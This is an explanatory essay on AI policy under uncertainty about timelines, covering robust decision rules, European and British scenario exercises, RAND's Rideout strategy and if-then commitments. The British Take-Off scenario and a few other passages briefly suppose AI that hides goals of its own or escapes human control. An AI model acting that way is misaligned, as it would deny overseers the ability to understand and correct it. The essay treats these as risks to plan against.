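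| Plan | Early arrival | No arrival | Largest regret | Has the highest expected value if the chance of early arrival is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore AI | 0 | 10 | 7 | below 25% |
| Staged preparation | 6 | 8 | 2 | 25 to 80% |
| All-out preparation | 7 | 4 | 6 | above 80% |

The last column comes from writing *p* for the chance of early arrival:

- Ignore AI: 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 10*p*
- Staged preparation: 6*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 2*p*
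- All-out preparation: 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 3*p*

The first two are equal when *p* is 25 per cent, and the last two when it is 80 per cent. A minister who puts *p* at 30 per cent should therefore choose the same plan as one who puts it at 70 per cent. Nearly all middling credences fall between these two thresholds.

Several decision rules don't require probabilities. A worst-case rule picks the plan whose worst score is highest, which is staged preparation, with 6. A least-regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is also staged preparation, with 2. A robust satisficing rule picks the plan that is good enough in the most futures. If a score of 5 is good enough, only staged preparation meets that standard in both futures.

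These rules agree here because staged preparation happens to score well, but small changes to the numbers can make them disagree. If a government is satisfied with a score of 4, all-out preparation also passes in both futures. If it insists on 7, every plan passes in exactly one future, so the satisficing rule can't be used to choose between them. A weakness of the worst-case rule is that it would still select staged preparation even if ignoring AI were worth 1,000 in a future without transformative AI, whereas the least-regret rule would switch to ignoring AI.

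A compromise can also look robust but be a mistake. Suppose staged preparation is so half-hearted that it scores only 3 if AI arrives early and 6 if it does not. Its largest regret is then 4, still the lowest of the three policies, so a government following the least-regret rule would choose it. But it does not have the highest expected value at any probability of early AI. The government would do better on average in both futures by tossing a coin between ignoring AI and preparing all-out, which would score an average of 3.5 if AI arrives early and 7 if it does not.

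### The case for robustness and against it

*Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), examines whether robust satisficing is a good rule for decisions with very long-lasting effects. The obvious alternative is to make a best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value, as the philosopher John Broome recommends for climate change. The objection is that the policy that is best on that guess may be terrible if other probabilities, which the evidence does not rule out, are correct.

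In the table's mild example, a government that guesses a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI should ignore AI, which has an expected value of 9 against 7.8 for staged preparation. But the evidence may also be compatible with a 60 per cent chance, at which ignoring AI is worth only 4 and staged preparation 6.8. Staged preparation loses 1.2 relative to ignoring AI if the chance is 10 per cent and gains 2.8 if it is 60 per cent.

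Mogensen and Thorstad are also uneasy about rules that use only the most pessimistic probability, or only the most pessimistic and the most optimistic, since these ignore the rest. A robust rule instead depends on how many of the reasonable probabilities make a policy's expected value high enough. If the government considers every probability from 0 to 100 per cent and wants an expected value of at least 6, ignoring AI meets that target at probabilities up to 40 per cent, all-out preparation meets it from 67 per cent upwards, and staged preparation meets it at every probability.

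But counting this way may bring back the probabilities the method was supposed to avoid. To say that staged preparation does well on "more" of the range, the government has to treat each percentage point as equally important. If this means it thinks each one equally likely to be correct, its credence in early arrival is the average, 50 per cent, and it could have maximised expected value from the start.

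A possible reply from Mogensen and Thorstad is that when evidence is thin, the right state of mind may be a range of probabilities, none of which is correct. Counting those probabilities would then not be a way of guessing the correct one. They doubt this will persuade everyone, partly because users of the method often call probabilities "unknown", as if a correct one existed. The reply also fails for anyone who counts futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

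Counting the probabilities on which each policy is best can put a policy at a disadvantage when there are several similar versions of it. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice to an election in which each probability has a vote. In the table, staged preparation is the best plan on 55 of the 100 percentage points, ignoring AI on 25 and all-out preparation on 20. If officials drew up three slightly different versions of staged preparation, each best on about 18 points, ignoring AI would win with 25, although nothing about AI or the government's goals had changed. Counting the probabilities on which each policy is good enough avoids this problem, because the same probability can count for all three versions.

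The same argument counts against regret, which users of robust decision making often prefer. Suppose a crash programme were added to the table, scoring 13 if AI arrives early and 0 if it does not. Every other plan would then have more regret in the early future. The largest regret of staged preparation would rise from 2 to 7, while that of all-out preparation would stay at 6. The least-regret rule would therefore switch from staged to all-out preparation because of a programme that it does not select.

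Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that a fixed standard is better than regret, particularly for preventing catastrophes, because a disaster that nobody could have avoided involves no regret. They leave open whether some other voting system would be better than both. They also note that there is no record yet of successful long-term decisions made in this way, because it is too early to know the long-term results.

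*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) suggests that such methods mostly help people decide which plans and futures to put in the table, and that philosophers who look to them for a decision rule are partly mistaken about their use. A government that had never thought of staged preparation would ignore AI below a probability of 46 per cent and prepare all-out above it. However good its rule, it would do worse than it needed to at every probability between 25 and 80 per cent.

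Choosing which futures to test also involves compromises. Helgeson describes a study of California's water supply that began with 16 uncertain factors. A search program reduced these to two simple scenarios, which used three of the factors and contained 75 per cent of the cases in which the state's preferred plan failed. The scenarios were easy to understand and discuss, but the plan succeeded in nearly 40 per cent of the cases they contained. Because they were based on where one plan failed, they could also be a poor guide to the weak points of its rivals. Analysts can reduce this bias by repeating the exercise starting from a different plan.

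### Twenty options for Europe

A European think tank has tried something similar for AI policy. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five ways in which the technology could develop, and the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* looks for policies that would help Europe in all of them. The second study summarises the five futures as follows:

- **Plateau:** Progress slows because data run short and AI agents remain unreliable, while openly available models spread.
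- **Big AI:** Progress continues at its current pace, and a few companies dominate.
- **Arms Race:** The United States and China compete for the lead, safety comes second, and both press Europe to take sides.
- **Diplomacy:** A serious incident, or strong evidence of catastrophic risk, brings governments to negotiate.
- **Takeoff:** AI fully automates AI research, and capabilities grow very quickly.

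The middle three futures differ more in politics than in how fast AI advances. Two officials who expect the same AI timelines could therefore need different policies if one expects a treaty and the other a trade war.

The centre's staff began with a list of more than forty policies. Many came from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study by RAND Europe and the centre. It concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe was not ready. Europe had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. Negele and colleagues did not recommend particular actions but asked the President of the European Commission to order a preparedness report.

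Seven of the centre's staff then assessed every policy separately. They scored its urgency, political prospects and difficulty from 1 to 3, and judged how it would perform in each of the five futures, including whether it might do harm. They also stated how confident they were in recommending it and picked their ten favourites. The centre kept twenty policies that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to those that staff recommended with high confidence and often picked as favourites. Six of the twenty aim to make Europe more competitive, seven to make it less dependent on others, and seven to give it more influence over how the world governs AI.

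### Three of the options in all five futures

The table summarises the centre's assessments of three of the twenty policies in each of the five futures. The "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would be an international research institution with enough computing power to work on the most advanced AI.

| Future | Hire AI experts into government | Complete EU capital markets | Create a CERN for AI |
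|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Valuable for managing how people use AI, but less is at stake | Valuable for funding adoption, but less urgent | Valuable as lasting research capacity |
| Big AI | Important for regulating dominant companies | Critical, because money decides who can compete | Important for checking foreign companies' systems |
| Arms Race | Essential for assessing risks and acting on them | Critical, for the same reason | Critical as an independent source of expertise |
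| Diplomacy | Vital for negotiating agreements and checking compliance | Important, because Europe brings more to the talks | Critical for credibility as a mediator |
| Takeoff | Essential for assessing risks and acting on them | Essential for raising money quickly | Highly valuable for trying other approaches to safety |

Hiring experts is arguably the most robust policy. Even governments that pay outsiders for advice need staff who can ask the right questions and judge between conflicting answers. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 500-page Dutch report on AI that took three and a half years to write and, by the centre's account, never mentions large language models. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months by departing from normal civil service hiring. The EU's AI Office, with lower salaries and slower procedures, mostly had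 to settle for more junior staff.

The earlier table gives a rough idea of why expertise matters most to a government with a middling credence. If the chance of early arrival is 50 per cent, staged preparation has an expected value of 7. A government that could find out in advance which future was coming would prepare all-out in one and ignore AI in the other, for an average of

0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.5.

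Perfect foresight would thus be worth 1.5. If the chance were 5 per cent, the government would ignore AI anyway, and foresight would be worth 0.35. These are upper limits, because no expert has perfect foresight. Information is worth more to a government whose choice might depend on it.

Staff hired from AI companies may favour their old employers, so the centre recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period between jobs. Security clearance can take 6 to 18 months, which would be a serious delay in the Takeoff scenario. Experts also need some authority over decisions, or they will only add another layer of advice.

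Completing capital markets means giving the EU's 27 countries common rules on insolvency, financial supervision and investment, so that savings can move more easily to growing companies. The centre reports that European companies received only 6 per cent of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups in 2023. EU pension funds put 0.018 per cent of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9 per cent for American funds. Cheaper finance would also help companies that make batteries or medicines, so the reform would be worthwhile even if AI proved disappointing.

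The reform's weakness is that it could take too long. The centre gives it the lowest mark for political prospects and the highest for difficulty, because governments would have to change financial rules they have defended for decades. The centre also says that in Takeoff, Europe's capacity to act must already be in place. If the reform took ten years to have an effect, Ord's distribution gives a chance of a little over 40 per cent that transformative AI would arrive first. The reform is robust in that it would help in every future if finished, but a government that expects Takeoff before 2030 should not rely on it.

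The value of the CERN for AI depends far more on which future arrives. Its researchers would look for safer kinds of AI that companies neglect, develop safety methods for others to use, and apply AI to problems such as climate and pandemics. The centre would invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan to join from the start. Under the proposal, Europe is not expected to build systems that compete with the best American and Chinese ones, but it would need to do advanced research of its own to judge them.

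The centre says the institution would have limited downside in Plateau, but that is hard to reconcile with its warning that "scale is non-negotiable" because small projects have repeatedly failed to matter. Computing power on that scale is expensive and ages quickly. If AI progress stalled in 2029, member countries could be left paying for a very large laboratory whose main purpose had become less pressing. After finding this weakness, an analyst using robust decision making would revise the plan, for example by renting computing power for the first few years and building only if progress continued. The revision is worth testing, though it might fail for the reason the centre gives, that a small institution would attract neither the best researchers nor much attention.

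### Scores instead of simulations

The water agency's analysts defined failure and counted how often their plan failed, whereas the centre's evaluators used their own judgement to assess policies against five stories. A computer model would not necessarily have done better, because no model of AI, European politics and American and Chinese strategy is nearly as reliable as a model of a water supply. But relying on judgement makes it harder to discover that a favoured policy fails. The published assessments sometimes rate a policy as less useful in one of the futures, for example because rapid automation in Takeoff might bypass Europe's traditional industries, but none describes a future in which the policy would do harm.

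Part of the explanation is that the centre used the five futures both to find policies and to test them. A policy devised for Arms Race is likely to look good in Arms Race. Another part is that the assessments mostly cover whether a policy would help, and seldom whether the same money or political effort would help more elsewhere. Better roads, for example, would also help in all five futures, but that doesn't make them the best use of the money. Lempert and colleagues ask for plans that do well compared with the alternatives, which is a much harder test.

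Giving extra weight to confidence and favourites may also reward policies that are merely popular with the evaluators. In Mogensen and Thorstad's election, each voter represents a different set of probabilities, so a policy with many votes does well on many views of the future. The centre's evaluators were seven colleagues who may share the same view. The centre had also promoted some of the policies, including the CERN for AI, in earlier publications. Outside evaluators with different timelines, including a few convinced sceptics, would have made agreement more informative.

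The study is not entirely consistent about its priorities. Its summary lists six very urgent options, including hiring experts and protecting AI models against misuse. The conclusion also refers to six, but discusses digital regulation and semiconductors instead of those two. The centre describes the scores as subjective and indicative.

The centre favours policies that are politically realistic and leaves out many that suit only one future. The first preference is understandable in advice to governments, and it is not absolute, since three of the twenty policies have the lowest mark for political prospects. The second is a bigger problem because it can exclude the best hedges, and policies that work in only one future can make the whole set more robust. Suppose one policy is worth 1 in each of the five futures, while an emergency plan for AI that escapes human control is worth 20 in Takeoff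 and nothing in the others. A government that gives Takeoff a 10 per cent chance should value the emergency plan at 2, twice as much as the other policy.

The centre wants governments to treat its options as a whole. It warns against "cherry-picking" and argues that adopting only some of them could leave Europe with fragments that cannot compete with rival powers. A CERN for AI, for instance, would need the data centres that another option is meant to provide. Yet the evaluators scored each policy separately, and the centre acknowledges that its method does not capture how the policies depend on one another. If a policy works only alongside others, its individual score is weak evidence of whether it is robust.

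This matters because governments rarely adopt a whole programme. Even if each of the twenty had a 90 per cent chance of adoption, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them went through would be

0.9²⁰ = 0.12, or 12 per cent.

The warning is too strong for some of the options. A finance ministry can hire three people who understand AI whether or not anyone builds a new laboratory, and they will be useful in all five futures. A government choosing from the list should check what else each option needs in order to work, and start with those that can work alone.

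### The British scenarios

In Britain, the Government Office for Science gives departments scenarios of AI's future so they can test their own policies. More than 70 experts helped build the first set in 2023. They identified five important uncertainties about AI in 2030: its capability, who has access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. Taking two extremes for each gives 32 combinations. The office removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

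The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced this set in June. The office worked with the AI Security Institute and the technology department to rewrite the evidence and the stories. It also added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because AI can be widely used without replacing many workers. Like the first set, published in the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the new stories leave out any action by the British government, so that departments can add a policy and see what difference it makes.

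Suppose a department plans to offer 200,000 training places a year to people who lose office jobs to AI. The last column of the table shows invented figures for how many places each future might require.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Places needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, and few jobs disappear | 50,000 |
| Open Frontier | AI is no more capable, but cheap open models spread, misuse outpaces defences, and many jobs disappear | 200,000 |
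| Augmented Growth | AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, but people stay involved and many new jobs appear | 150,000 |
| Transformation Economy | AI is equally capable, but employers replace people on a large scale and most profits go abroad | 1,000,000 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and hides goals of its own | Training may not help |

The plan works in three futures and fails in two, and doubling the number of places would not fix either failure. The department could instead keep the 200,000 places and add income support that rises automatically with unemployment. Testing the revised plan would then reveal a weakness in tax revenue that a department responsible for training might not otherwise have considered, because the government would need far more money just as profits were leaving the country.

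The first two scenarios also show that planning requires more than a forecast of AI's capability. Both have the lowest capability score, but security measures contain most of the harm in one and struggle to in the other.

The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that the office recommends six actions to departments. Officials should ask how they would meet their objectives in each future, decide what to measure to tell which one is approaching, and find where their plans fail. They should also look for changes that would help in several futures and identify which ones they can make now. This method is close to RAND's but uses workshops instead of a computer.

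The Government Office for Science says that departments have widely used the first set to stress-test policies and that they regularly ask for it. Its foreword and summary do not mention any decision that changed as a result. The water agency's case is more convincing because it includes the original plan, the conditions in which it failed, the revision and the number of failures that remained. A British department could publish the same four things after a workshop. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether a test improved a policy or confirmed what officials already wanted to do.

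The office deliberately gives no probabilities. This lets people with very different timelines join the discussion, but a department still has to decide how much to spend preparing for a future such as Take-Off. To decide, it needs only to judge whether the probability of that future is above or below a threshold, such as the 25 and 80 per cent in the earlier table.

Departments should also add a faster scenario than any in the set, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In Take-Off, this happens from 2029 onwards. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds of something similar happening before 2028 if nobody slows development. A plan that depends on training new staff or passing a law by the end of 2028 could work in all five British scenarios but come too late in this one.

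## A United States strategy meant to work whenever AGI arrives

The United States has far more influence than a European government over the futures it tests its policies against, because most of the leading AI companies are American and China reacts to what the United States does with them. Racing might bring AGI sooner and frighten China, a nuclear-armed rival, but holding back might let China build AGI first.

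In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for the United States that does not depend on knowing when AGI will arrive. They want the country to concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, and to leave its leaders as many options as possible afterwards. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

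### What Rideout involves

People who want to race to AGI usually believe in a first-mover advantage: the first country to get there would gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. Frelinger and Mueller think a race driven by this belief is a serious danger. Even if the belief is false, a government that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to neglect safety, sabotage its rival or attack before it is too late.

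According to *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an unsigned online assessment of the paper, Frelinger and Mueller identify five assumptions behind a sprint to AGI:

- The United States will get there first.
- The advantages will come quickly.
- Rivals will not take dangerous preventive action.
- The lead will last.
- Society will cope with the disruption.

Each is plausible, but a country that sprints relies on all five. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be

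0.8⁵ = 0.33, or 33 per cent.

Some of the assumptions make others less likely to hold. The faster and more lasting the advantage looks, the more reason rivals have to attack first.

The word "rideout" recalls nuclear strategy. A country that would lose its missiles in a surprise attack has to consider firing them at the first warning, which may be false. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built submarines and hardened silos that let each country ride out a first strike and still retaliate, so neither had much to gain from striking first.

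Frelinger and Mueller want to make American AI similarly hard to disable, and to develop countermeasures against rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The online assessment lists hardened, duplicated and dispersed infrastructure, protection for key staff, and two new agencies. A National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up countermeasures. If AI helped a rival track submarines, for instance, the navy might need new decoys within months.

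Mueller had earlier grouped the ways to prevent an attack on AGI projects under three headings: making it likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance. His chapter appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Suppose a rival thinks that sabotaging American data centres would be worth 100 and has a 60 per cent chance of success. Retaliation would cost the rival 80, but the United States has only a 50 per cent chance of identifying the culprit. The rival expects to gain

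0.6 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 20.

If hardening halves the chance of success, this becomes a loss of 10. It becomes a loss of 4 if the chance of identification rises to 80 per cent, or if reassurance reduces the value of sabotage to the rival to 60. Hardening works even against an attacker who is sure of staying hidden, which matters because Mueller expects many cyberattacks and acts of sabotage to be hard to trace.

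Rideout competes with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which great powers threaten to sabotage or attack any rival project that seems close to dominance. Mazarr, also of RAND, criticises MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. According to the online assessment, Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states could tell when a rival was close to AGI.

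The assessment objects that their own intelligence centre would have the same difficulty. A partial answer is that a rival has to build, test and deploy a new weapon, which usually leaves more traces than training a model, though this is much less true of cyber weapons. The assessment also warns that China could mistake hardening for war preparations, which would undo some of the reassurance.

### No-regret steps and the case for resilience

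In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) surveyed existing AI strategy documents and drew up six archetypal strategies to help policymakers consider the full range, without arguing for any single one. They also recommend several "no-regret" steps that the government could take before choosing a direction, as foundations for a comprehensive strategy.

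The idea is popular in Washington. In January, the Federation of American Scientists brought experts and two members of Congress together to discuss "no-regrets" preparations for AGI (FAS 2026). Critics of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan have used the same phrase to complain that the plan avoids hard choices. *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay by someone who worked on the plan, defends its approach. The essay argues for foundations that would suit a world with transformative AI without assuming that one is coming, because regulation is hard to undo and nobody yet knows what problems it would have to solve. A reader replied that waiting is risky too, since good policies may become harder to pass as the politics of AI grows more heated.

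Almost any step that costs money will cause some regret if it turns out not to be needed, so "low-regret", the term in the title of *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, is more accurate than "no-regret". The article gives another reason to prepare early: disruption from AI could provoke a backlash and badly designed laws, such as broad bans on new data centres.

Rideout is low-regret at best. Frelinger and Mueller call it relatively cheap, but this is doubtful according to the online assessment, because duplicating and dispersing infrastructure costs money and takes engineers away from other work.

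Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, goes further, arguing that resilience could help a country win. He compares the race to AGI to a sprint followed by a marathon. During the marathon, countries benefit from AI year after year but also suffer accidents, misuse and unrest, and the winner is the country with the most benefit left after subtracting the harm. Jackson argues that many of these accidents will be unavoidable because companies are putting unpredictable AI into systems so complex and tightly connected that nobody can foresee how failures will combine.

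In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up with costs only 5 per cent lower eventually overtakes the country that reached advanced AI first. The table gives a numerical example in which both countries gain 100 a year from AI and the first country starts three years earlier.

| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
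| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 63 years |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | After 18 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 6 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |

A small advantage in resilience therefore matters only if AI does nearly as much harm as good. Even then, the advantage disappears if the winner keeps a small technological lead. If the runner-up's benefits were also 5 per cent lower, it would gain 4.75 a year in the third row and never catch up.

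Jackson's practical suggestions don't depend on the United States winning a race to AGI. Companies could limit how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour. Power and water operators could keep manual controls, and data centre operators could develop ways to shut off one customer's AI without disconnecting other customers. These measures would help with today's AI agents as well as AGI, so they would be useful even if AGI took another 30 years.

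### Decisions that have to be ready before a crisis

RAND has also studied how officials might react when AGI seems close. In its Day After AGI exercises, participants advise the President on a fictional crisis, with one person playing the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Girven, who also works on the exercises at RAND, writes that even experienced policymakers struggled with it.

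At the start, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

Participants had to judge whether these technical claims were true and how much time they had to act. Their answers depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and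 discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The government could prepare for much of this now. Participants wanted it to be able to assess quickly whether a new system would bring a lasting advantage, and to have an agreed way of working with AI companies. It could also decide in advance which procedures it may shorten in an emergency, and what a company must disclose when it asks for help. Checking claims about AI progress takes practice even when there is no emergency, as the wide range in METR's estimate for Anthropic shows.

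Six runs of one scenario are better evidence of how officials reason than of what a real crisis would be like. A scenario that opens with a Chinese moonshot may also make racing seem natural. RAND has run other exercises that start differently. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts faced a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, uses 26 games about economic disruption to identify the plans and capabilities that participants thought the country would need beforehand.

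### If the first country keeps its lead

Whether Rideout is a good idea depends largely on how fast AI could improve itself, the same question that divided the Two Moonshots participants. Unlike nuclear weapons, AGI might be able to improve itself. The online assessment argues that if it could do so fast enough, a country that rode out the transition might only delay its own irrelevance, because it could be unable to catch up even with every data centre and power station intact.

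A mathematical model published by RAND treats the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks. A much simpler version can show how likely a lasting lead must be before Rideout becomes the worse choice. Suppose that:

- Racing gives the United States an 80 per cent chance of reaching AGI first and a 15 per cent chance of a disaster, such as a war.
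- Rideout gives it a 60 per cent chance of being first and a 5 per cent chance of a disaster.
- A disaster is worth 0. If the lead lasts, being first is worth 100 and being second 0. If it doesn't last, either place is worth 80.

Racing is then worth 68 whether or not the lead lasts, since 0.85 × 0.8 × 100 and 0.85 × 80 are equal. Rideout is worth 0.95 × 0.6 × 100 = 57 if the lead lasts and 0.95 × 80 = 76 if it doesn't. If *q* is the credence that the lead will last, Rideout is better as long as

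76 − 19*q* > 68, which means *q* < 42 per cent.

The table shows how this threshold changes with the effects of racing.

| Chance of being first if the United States races | 10% chance of disaster | 15% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 76% | Rideout is always better |
| 80% | 21% | 42% | 63% |

These figures apply only if AGI arrives within the period the strategy covers. If it doesn't, racing will have wasted money and worsened relations with China. Suppose racing is then worth 3 less than Rideout. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in that period should race only if they think a lead would have at least a 58 per cent chance of lasting. Someone who puts the chance of AGI arriving below 21 per cent should not race even if they are certain a lead would last.

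The result also depends heavily on how much Rideout would slow the United States. Frelinger and Mueller don't want to restrict AI progress, and a hardened data centre can train the same models as a vulnerable one, though it may take longer to build. If Rideout left the United States with a 75 per cent chance of being first instead of 60 per cent, it would be worth 71 even if the lead lasted, and better than racing at any credence.

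Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives a reason to think the United States could tolerate some delay. It has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which Parrack considers a more important advantage than a few months' lead in research. More computing power allows more AI researchers to run more experiments at once. But the same advantage could also help the United States turn an early lead into a lasting one, which makes racing more tempting.

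However, a lasting lead in AI need not mean domination. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues' volume, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep systems off any network. An article in Lawfare also argues that nuclear deterrence matters more to the race than AGI. If a country facing a rival's lasting lead could still deter an invasion, and coming second were therefore worth 40 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example would rise from 42 to 75 per cent.

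A person should therefore reject Rideout if they think that a lasting lead is more likely than not, that it would amount to domination, and that hardening would greatly slow the United States. Without the last two beliefs, they would need to be far more confident that the lead would last to reject it.

Some people think Rideout doesn't go far enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Hardened infrastructure would do little to stop a powerful AI that its own developers couldn't control. Sarah Kreps, however, argues that a faster and more open race might be more stable, because the risk of miscalculation is greatest while nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. Miles Brundage replies, in the same volume, that fierce competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security.

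### What Washington did in autumn 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

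The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Safety teams and auditors make sense whether AGI arrives early or late. They could start work before the earliest dates in the November forecasts, and they would still help prevent ordinary accidents if AGI took decades. Kokotajlo's and Narayanan's teams both support independent audits, even though they expect very different futures. But the auditors may have to start before the minimum standards exist, and a voluntary accord can't force a company to fix the problems they find. A later president could also drop the accord before AGI arrives.

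The task force is also a reasonable precaution whether or not AGI comes soon, if it hires people who can evaluate technical claims. It could become the team that the Two Moonshots participants wanted, and having it ready would save months in a crisis. An intelligence director is well placed to judge a report of a Chinese moonshot, but has less experience with power cuts or mass unemployment. Jackson's measures would also need to involve infrastructure operators and state governments.

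The chip rule depends much more on timing. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also recommends closing gaps in the chip controls.

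*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That delay could matter a great deal if AGI arrives in 2028. If AGI arrives after 2035, China may already have replaced American chips with its own, and the rule will have given it another reason to do so.

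The rule could also make sabotage more attractive. In the earlier example, hardening left the rival with an expected loss of 10. If fear of falling permanently behind raised the value of a successful attack from 100 to 140, the rival would instead expect to gain 2. The United States could reduce this danger by keeping the rule easy to relax in exchange for Chinese concessions. IFP wants the government to create options for international cooperation on the risks of automated AI research, and chip licences could be part of a deal.

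The auditors and the chip rule don't make data centres or power grids harder to attack. Large-scale hardening takes years, so much of it would come too late if AGI arrives early, but some protection could be ready within months. IFP recommends that government agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI, and test the guidelines in a government facility. Meanwhile, operators could test their manual controls. The next round of data centres could be stronger and more dispersed, since changing a design before construction costs far less than rebuilding later.

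## Commitments that take effect only when AI reaches a set level

Testing the manual controls at a power station costs little, so a government can do it regardless of what it expects from AI. Halting the training of new models or protecting them from the best foreign spies costs far more, and few people want to pay for either decades early. For expensive measures, governments and companies can instead agree on a trigger, which is an observable event or measurement that brings a commitment into force.

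Conditional commitments appeal to people who disagree about when AI will reach a given level, because they only have to agree on what to do if it does. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 can sign because they think the commitment will soon apply, and someone who thinks it will never arrive can sign because they don't expect to have to do anything.

### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the logic of option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. Suppose a dam would bring a gain of 10 if the valley is ordinary and a loss of 8 if it contains rare species, and the two are equally likely. Building now is worth 1 on average. If a survey would settle the question in a year, and the delay would cost 1 if the dam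 went ahead, waiting is worth

0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5.

The option value is the difference, 3.5. It would disappear if the survey couldn't distinguish the two kinds of valley, or if engineers could restore the valley for free. Companies that pay for the right to cancel a contract for computing power buy the same kind of option.

People disagree about which step in AI can't be undone. Those who worry most about bad regulation think it is passing a law, so they would wait by leaving companies alone. Others worry about losing control and think it is building a system that people can't shut down, so to them waiting means not building it. A trigger lets development continue up to an agreed point and requires safeguards beyond it.

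Karnofsky made the general case for such commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a chemical weapon, then certain safeguards must be in place. If they aren't ready, development or release has to wait.

### When a trigger beats acting now

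Suppose full controls on AI cost 10, an arrival that finds society unprepared costs 40, and the chance of arrival is 30 per cent. Acting now costs 10. Doing nothing costs 0.3 × 40 = 12 on average. The third choice is to spend 2 on monitoring and readiness and impose the controls only after a warning. If the warning has an 80 per cent chance of coming in time, this costs

2 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40) = 6.8.

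The trigger costs 3.2 less than the next cheapest plan, but it depends on the warning coming in time. If the chance of that is *w*, the cost is 14 − 9*w*, so the trigger beats acting now only if *w* is above about 44 per cent.

Whether a trigger is the cheapest plan also depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive. If there is an 80 per cent chance of timely warning, the trigger is cheapest when the chance of arrival is between 8 and 50 per cent. For someone who thinks arrival is 70 per cent likely, imposing the controls today is cheaper.

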